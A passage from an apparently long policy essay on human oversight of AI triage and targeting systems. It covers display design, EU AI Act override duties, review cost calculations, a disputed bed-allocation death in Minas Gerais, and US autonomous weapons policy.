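More information can easily make a hurried decision worse. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model. The FDA warns against information overload even for software whose users have time to review. It recommends putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available.

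An extra 12 seconds per patient can also cause long delays when a department is busy. In the earlier example, one nurse takes an average of four minutes for each patient that the system hands over. If the display adds 12 seconds to that, the average time from hand-over to a finished assessment rises from 12 to 14 minutes when she receives ten patients an hour, and from one hour to three and a half hours when she receives fourteen. A requirement that is harmless at quiet times could therefore be dangerous when the department is nearly full.

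This is a good reason to keep the display short, but a weak argument against disclosure. The six lines contain 34 words and would replace the paragraphs a model otherwise writes, so they could save time. Physicians in the trial of accuracy cues and traffic lights did better when they saw a little extra information about the advice, though they had more time than a triage nurse has.

The display should have to pass a separate trial. Nurses could rate the same cases under a realistic time limit with all six lines, with one line removed at a time, and with only the recommendation. Any line that slows them down without improving their decisions should move to the log. When time is short, the display could show only the recommendation and the missing fact, which take about three seconds to read.

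### Whether strict requirements would keep out useful tools

Delaying a tool that works can lead to deaths. The triage system that Taylor and colleagues evaluated seems to have helped nurses find critically ill patients, and a long approval process would have postponed that benefit. The EU concluded that its rules were more burdensome than it had expected.

How much delay for testing is worthwhile depends on how likely the tool is to help. Suppose a tool has a 70% chance of preventing 10 missed emergencies a year and a 30% chance of causing 30 more a year. If hospitals use it immediately for two years without learning whether it helps, they should expect four additional missed emergencies (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4). If they test it for six months and then use it for the remaining 18 only if it helps, they should expect to prevent about 10. But if the chance that it helps is 95%, they should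 expect to prevent 16 by using it immediately and about 14 by testing it first.

These numbers are invented and depend on the test always giving the right answer. They suggest that requirements should be strictest for new systems with little evidence and lighter for systems with a good record in similar hospitals. A hospital can collect much of the evidence by running a system silently, rating real patients without showing anyone the ratings. This adds no time at the desk and can't mislead nurses, but it doesn't show how they would respond to the advice.

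Both regulators already make some exceptions for lower-risk tools. The European Commission would exempt a system that only shows first responders the locations and body temperatures of casualties, without ranking them. This exemption allows useful tools, but it also gives vendors a reason to describe a rating as mere information. Testing whether the output changes staff decisions would be more reliable than accepting the vendor's description.

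Strict rules for official tools could also push staff towards unofficial ones. Kellogg and colleagues warn that individuals may set up language models for private use without telling their organisation. A nurse who finds the hospital's system too slow might type the symptoms into a chatbot on her own phone, where no local threshold would apply and the hospital would have no log. Kellogg and colleagues suggest giving people recognition and resources for disclosing such use, which would probably work better than an unenforceable ban.

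The same problem is larger outside hospitals, where patients at home will have the least protection if regulators apply these requirements only to professional systems. A consumer chatbot would need a simpler version, because a frightened person can do little with a cost ratio or a list of inputs. It could ask the decisive question, recommend one action, and tell the person to call an ambulance if they cannot answer. Regulators could test it by withholding the same facts, but with members of the public instead of written cases.

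## Where human override should remain

A display that shows a nurse the model's advice is wrong helps the patient only if the nurse can change what happens next. European law requires that high-risk systems allow this, but it barely covers the conditions that determine whether she can do it in practice, such as how many seconds she has and what she can do instead.

Human review delays care, and reviewers reject some correct advice along with the errors, so requiring it for every decision could leave patients worse off. The case for a human decision is strongest when a system would lower a patient's priority, deny someone scarce treatment, or kill someone. The objections are serious even in those cases. A dispute over a bed-ranking system in Brazil also suggests that it can be hard to find out afterwards whether anyone could have overruled the software.

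### Four chances to intervene

People can intervene before, during or after an automated decision. Under an approval rule, the system cannot act until someone agrees. Under a veto, the system displays its planned action and carries it out when a countdown ends, unless someone objects. A stop halts a system that is already running, for one patient or for a whole hospital. An appeal comes after the decision and can reverse it if that is still possible, or lead to compensation and a change in the system.

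| Form | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A nurse confirms a lower rating | She approves dozens an hour without reading them |
| Veto during a countdown | A crew can cancel a launch within 15 seconds | The countdown ends before they understand the screen |
| Power to stop a running system | A hospital switches off automated triage | Nobody has kept the old procedure working |
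| Appeal afterwards | A family challenges a place in the queue | The patient dies before anyone hears the appeal |

When nobody responds to a model's proposal, an approval rule blocks it and a veto rule lets it through. Suppose a model proposes lowering the urgency ratings of 100 patients in a night, and the nurse, busy with a cardiac arrest, never looks at 20 of them. Under an approval rule, those 20 keep their ratings. Under a veto rule, the system lowers all 20, and if 10% of those changes are wrong, two patients are in danger and nobody has reviewed their cases. If the model had proposed raising the ratings instead, the approval rule would be the dangerous one.

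Approval can become a formality when requests are frequent. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also point out that "human in the loop" combines two jobs, preventing unintended harm (from aviation) and authorising a serious action (from autonomous weapons). Preventing harm takes continuous attention, and a person tired from it may judge badly when they have to authorise a serious action.

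### What makes an override real

A nurse with a formal right to overrule a model also needs enough time to do so. The six-line display takes about 12 seconds to read, so a 20-second countdown leaves her about eight seconds to decide and respond, and none if she notices the alert eight seconds late.

A clinician who may override the model needs information that doesn't come from it. At the triage desk, she can look at a patient with a headache and ask how fast the pain came on, while a doctor reviewing the same case from another building has only the record.

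Authority to override a model means that a change made by the person using it takes effect at once. If the software rejects the change, or a manager has to approve it the next morning, she can only make a suggestion. She also needs a workable alternative, because rejecting a model's choice of hospital achieves little if she has no list of other hospitals to call.

Finally, overriding the model must not be more work or more risky for a nurse than accepting its rating. If accepting a rating takes one click and rejecting it takes 30 seconds of typing, 20 rejections take ten minutes of a shift. The deterrent is stronger if the hospital investigates only nurses who rejected the advice and turned out to be wrong, because following the model then becomes the safe choice for a nurse, whatever she thinks is best for the patient. A hospital could remove much of this imbalance by asking for reasons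 in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections.

The hospital could check all five conditions with a drill. During ordinary shifts, it would add simulated patients with wrong ratings and count how often staff corrected a rating before it took effect. It should also include some with correct ratings, to see how often staff changed those.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to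 people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties clearly cover overriding an output and stopping a system, but they do not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Appeals get less attention. Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions that seriously affect them, but not to a new decision.

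Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A court could take this to mean that an emergency nurse must have enough time to review a rating, but the article sets no minimum review time and does not require evidence that staff catch errors. A vendor could plausibly comply by adding an override button, even if staff have no time to read the screen it appears on. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must be able to do but rarely addressing whether they can do it at each decision point.

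Article 14 is also among the duties that the EU has postponed, so it will not apply to triage tools before December 2027.

### When a review is worth the delay

A simple calculation can show whether a review is likely to help. Let *e* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. A reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct answers. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong decision, *h* the harm from each minute of delay, and *t* the length of the review in minutes.

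Without a review, the expected loss is e·L. With one, some of the model's errors remain, the reviewer adds some new ones, and the patient waits:

[e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f]·L + h·t

The review pays if this total is less than e·L, which simplifies to

[e·d − (1 − e)·f]·L > h·t

Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but changes 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. A wrong decision causes 100 units of harm, and each minute of delay causes one. Before counting delay, review prevents an average of (0.05 − 0.018) × 100 = 3.2 units of harm per case, so it reduces total harm if it takes two minutes but increases it if it takes four. The table shows how the result changes with different values for these invented figures.

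| Situation | Gain from better decisions | Harm from delay | Does the review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures, two minutes | 3.2 | 2 | Yes |
| Original figures, four minutes | 3.2 | 4 | No |
| Thirty seconds, catching only 20% of errors | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| Model wrong in 3% of cases, two minutes | −0.4 | 2 | No |
| Model wrong in 30% of cases, four minutes | 13.6 | 4 | Yes |

In this example, cutting the review to thirty seconds makes it worse than no review, because the reviewer catches too few errors to make up for the delay and the correct answers they change to wrong ones. A hospital that cannot spare two minutes for the review would do better to skip it.

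As models improve, routine review becomes harder to justify. With these catch and spoil rates, a reviewer does more harm than good once the model's error rate falls below about 3.8%, even if the review takes no time. But a low average error rate can include groups of cases with a much higher one. If the model is wrong for 30% of headache patients with no recorded speed of onset, reviewing those patients is well worth four minutes. The calculation therefore supports selective review over reviewing every case.

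Real reviewers can wrongly override far more than 2% of a model's correct answers. The counts in the skin disease study by Chanda and colleagues imply that the model was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians' final answers were right in 608 (82.6%). The physicians avoided 31 of the model's 92 errors but answered wrongly in 67 cases where it was right. In the formula, *d* is about 34% and *f* about 10%, so their review lowered accuracy even before counting any delay. But they were answering set questions, and a nurse with the patient in front of her might do better.

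### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives equal weight to a death from a model's error and a death from a nurse's error. Relatives and courts may see a difference, because a nurse can explain her decision and answer for it. But requiring a person to approve each decision does not guarantee this kind of responsibility. If a nurse has ten seconds and no independent information, the requirement mainly determines who is blamed for an error.

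Patients may also have rights that do not depend on average accuracy. Someone who is refused an intensive care bed might reasonably expect a doctor to have considered her case, even if a machine would have made slightly fewer mistakes overall. The machine's errors could also fall mostly on patients who speak the local language badly, and an average would not show this.

Rare disasters hardly affect a trial's result either. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a fault that harms 200 patients at once, perhaps after a model update. That averages 0.2 patients a day, and a trial lasting a few months would probably not record one. The hospital would still want someone who could recognise such a fault and switch the system off, but having that person check every rating would make little sense.

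The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, but people's performance can change, for example if they lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers commonly use human feedback in training, so careless approvals could reinforce a model's faulty behavior.

The formula also assumes that a correct answer exists. If two patients need the last intensive care bed and experienced doctors disagree about who should have it, there is no agreed error rate to enter.

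### A death in Minas Gerais

In Brazil's public health service, doctors known as regulators decide where to send patients who need a bed in another hospital. On 19 May 2026 the state of Minas Gerais replaced SUSfácil, the software its regulators had used since 2006, with a platform called Core-MG. Hospitals fill in mandatory fields, and the system uses them to produce priority indicators that help classify patients by severity, according to *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*, an article from the state government's news service, Agência Minas.

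Two weeks later, Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, 32, sought help for gallstones. Spider's Web's *Algorytm uznał, że pacjentka nie potrzebuje OIOM-u. Pięć dni później zmarła* (2026) relays what her family told the Brazilian news programme MG1. Her condition worsened quickly at a hospital in São João Nepomuceno. She lost feeling in her hands and legs, needed a breathing tube and began to bleed. The family went to court to speed up a transfer to intensive care. A bed became available on 6 June in Oliveira, about 300 kilometres away, and she died a few hours after a private plane took her there.

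Molina's twin sister, the lawyer Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, says that Molina should have had a priority score of 10 but the system accepted only 6.8. According to Furtado, patients with scores of 6.9 or 8 went ahead of Molina, and doctors could not raise her score even though they kept entering new test results. Furtado blames the system for taking the judgement of severity away from doctors who could see the patient.

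The state health department rejects this. It told MG1 that Molina went into the system immediately, that the search extended to other regions and private hospitals, and that a bed had to suit her clinical needs. It also said that Core-MG had not changed the medical criteria and that more than 200 doctors supervise the assessments. Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma* describes the system's rating as a first classification, after which regulators reassess each request.

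The family and the state could both be partly right. Regulators may have reviewed Molina's case without being able to change the score, or they may have been able to change it and decided not to. The doctors would have lacked a real override only in the first situation. A record of each attempted change, with the name of the person or program that rejected it, would show which happened.

Lack of time seems a less likely explanation than lack of authority. By the state's figures, the platform received about 4,500 requests a day in its first month. If 200 doctors each worked an eight-hour shift five days a week, they would have about 15 minutes per request. That is long compared with the time available at a triage desk, but a patient who deteriorates over several days needs more than one assessment. The state's deputy health secretary, Poliana Lopes, acknowledged at a public hearing on 1 July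 that staff with only secondary-level qualifications had at some point done work related to regulation. She said this was not the department's current model, according to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026).

Even a wrong score would not prove that the system caused the death. If no suitable bed was free earlier, a score of 10 would have changed nothing. The death certificate lists septic shock as the cause, and Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* reports that doctors were still investigating whether botulism or another condition had contributed. To find out whether the ranking mattered, investigators would need a list of the intensive care beds assigned between 2 and 6 June, with the scores and clinical needs of the patients who got them.

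It is also unclear whether the priority score comes from a machine-learning model or from a fixed formula based on the mandatory fields. In Agência Minas' *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*, from October 2025, the state's health secretary says that AI will speed up the filtering and matching of data to find beds. Nothing published so far shows that a generative model was involved, so the case is better evidence about override than about language models.

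The state reports that deaths fell by 36% in the first month compared with the same period a year earlier, and that average waits also fell. If the fall in deaths is real and the new platform caused it, switching the platform off could have caused more deaths than it prevented. But the state published the percentage without the number of deaths or how it was calculated, and the new platform handled many more requests than the old one. At the July hearing, prosecutors complained that they could not get some of the platform's figures, including how many patients had died while waiting for a bed.

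Opponents had tried to stop the system before Molina fell ill. Estado de Minas (2026) reports that a judge suspended it at the request of state prosecutors, who argued that the change was too abrupt and that existing records could not move automatically from SUSfácil. *Prefeitura cobra Estado após mudança em sistema de regulação provocar superlotação* (2026) dates the order to 22 May and adds that the president of the state's highest court later lifted it. He found no concrete proof of a general collapse in care and thought an immediate return to SUSfácil could cause more instability.

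Stopping the system had therefore become risky soon after it started. The State Health Council had asked for a gradual launch, beginning in regions with less demand. The old system would then have kept running elsewhere, and a judge or minister could have stopped the new one without making the whole state switch back at once. The city of Juiz de Fora sued the state on 9 June, and *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reports that the city's complaints also included poor data migration.

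### Who gets the last bed

One possible rule is that a person must decide who gets scarce treatment. A doctor can consider facts that the form has no field for, and the patient's family can ask her to explain her decision. She can also consider competing priorities when there is no agreed way to weigh them, such as helping the sickest patient or the one most likely to survive.

Through its In the Moment programme, DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, is exploring the opposite possibility, that software could make such choices as a chosen person would. The programme studies decisions that have no single right answer and on which experts disagree. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) describes the company's part in the first phase, which concerned military triage with few resources. Under an $11.5 million contract, Kitware built decision-makers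 from large language models and aligned them with "key decision-making attributes" that represent a person's priorities.

The software first assesses each possible action against those attributes and then recommends one, with reasons that a person can challenge. In an invented example, a medic has one unit of blood and two casualties. The only attribute is how strongly someone favours the sickest patient, from 0 to 1. A simple program could choose the action *a* whose score *s(a)* is closest to the decision-maker's own value *v*:

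choice = the action with the smallest |s(a) − v|

Giving the blood to the sicker casualty scores 0.9, and giving it to the one more likely to survive scores 0.3. Given the same facts, the program chooses the sicker casualty for a commander with a value of 0.8 and the other casualty for a commander with a value of 0.4, so the result depends on whose values the program follows.

Stating the attributes openly is better than hiding them, and it lets people debate priorities before an emergency. However, a recommendation can match a commander's values even if those values are wrong, and the casualties have had no say in them. Kitware is a contractor describing its own work, and it tested the software on synthetic patients, so its account cannot show how well the approach works in the field. Kitware concludes that a person must always be able to override the recommendation.

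The best argument against leaving the choice to a person is fairness. Two doctors may rank the same patients differently, and the same doctor may rank them differently at the end of a night shift. A published rule at least applies the same priorities to everyone. Human discretion also tends to favour patients whose relatives know whom to call or can afford a lawyer. The skin disease study also suggests that experts with the final say can make results worse.

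A reasonable compromise would be for public officials and clinicians to set the ranking rule in advance and publish it. Software could then apply the rule, but a doctor who had examined a patient could move her up or down the ranking for a recorded clinical reason. The change would take effect immediately, and a second doctor would review it within the hour to prevent favouritism. Under this arrangement, a doctor in São João Nepomuceno could have raised a score that was too low.

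### Raising urgency but not lowering it

A hospital could let a model raise a patient's urgency rating on its own but require a person to approve any reduction. Wrongly raising a rating usually leads to an unnecessary assessment, whereas wrongly lowering one may send home a patient with a bleed. The rule also adds no delay when the model finds a danger that the nurse has missed.

But attention is scarce too, so moving one patient up the queue delays others. Suppose ten patients arrive each hour, one of them urgent, and the urgent team can assess three an hour. By the queueing formula used earlier, an urgent patient waits an average of 30 minutes for a finished assessment. If the model also raises 15% of the other nine, 2.35 patients an hour join the urgent queue, and a rule meant to protect urgent patients triples their average wait to 92 minutes.

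The hospital could avoid much of this by having a raised rating automatically do no more than send a nurse for a quick look at the patient. The patient would join the urgent queue only if the nurse agreed. The hospital could also limit how many patients the model may raise each hour, and adjust the model's threshold if it kept reaching that limit.

Some benefit comes from lowering urgency ratings, which frees staff for sicker patients. In the three departments that Taylor and colleagues studied, nurses using a triage tool placed more patients at the two least urgent levels. The rule would still allow this, because the nurses made those decisions and the tool only recommended them.

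A rule against the model lowering urgency ratings gives no protection when the model provides the first rating. If a chatbot tells the woman with the headache to see a doctor next week, it has not lowered a rating, so the rule does not apply. The equivalent rule for first ratings would be that the system may not recommend routine care until it has answers to the questions that could reveal an emergency.

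### Approval of irreversible harm

Waiting for human approval can cause irreversible harm, which is a problem for the rule many people favor, that a human must approve any action that causes such harm. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds, a crew that needs 30 seconds to approve an interception will approve it too late. Human approval also does not ensure accuracy, since the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner after misreading correct data.

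American policy is less strict than this rule. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive permits such weapons but requires that they allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can consist of deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon.

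Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. An operator watches these systems and can halt them, but does not have to approve each shot. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare was therefore stricter than the department's policy.

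The directive applies to weapon systems, so a language model that only recommends targets to planners probably does not need the same senior approval, although the law of war and other testing rules still apply. A weapon that selects a single target may therefore face closer scrutiny than software that produces hundreds of targets for hurried staff to approve. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review set a stricter standard for nuclear weapons, requiring a human in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision to start or end their use.

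A workable version of the approval rule would depend on the target and the time available. Defensive fire at an object that can only be a missile could go ahead under limits that people have set beforehand. Those limits would have to be narrow, because the Patriot's definition of a missile was broad enough to include a friendly aircraft. A planned strike on a building would need approval from someone who had time to check the target, since planners can usually wait. If planners had too many targets to check properly, they would have to strike fewer.

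Keeping human override would sometimes lead to more deaths, because a model might be more accurate than a tired officer or a delay might let a launcher escape. The reason to accept those deaths is partly moral. A human should make each decision to kill a person or destroy a building, and be answerable for it. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would reject this argument wherever the model had a proven advantage, but so far no public evidence establishes one for generative models in targeting.

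### If nobody answers

Every rule that depends on a person needs a plan for when that person is busy, asleep or cut off. A hospital or military unit can choose in advance an action that follows automatically if nobody responds within a set time. For the woman with the headache, that action could be an urgent rating, because her estimated risk is above the hospital's threshold. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, and Directive 3000.09 similarly forbids them to choose new targets if they lose contact with the operator.

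This rule requires a safe action, and there may not be one. An ambulance sent to one caller is unavailable to the next. If staff fail to answer 10% of 200 alerts in a night, and each unanswered alert sends an ambulance, the service must make 20 extra trips. An enemy who knows the preset action can also exploit it, for example by jamming a weapon's radio link so that the weapon holds its fire. Staff may also answer fewer alerts once they know that a sensible action will follow anyway.

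An organisation can reduce these problems by choosing presets for particular situations and keeping the military ones secret. It should also treat a rising share of unanswered alerts as a sign that it has too few staff or too many alerts. When two patients need the same bed and the doctor does not answer, the preset should be to call another doctor first. If she does not answer either, the published ranking rule can determine who gets the bed, so that it does not stay empty while both patients wait.
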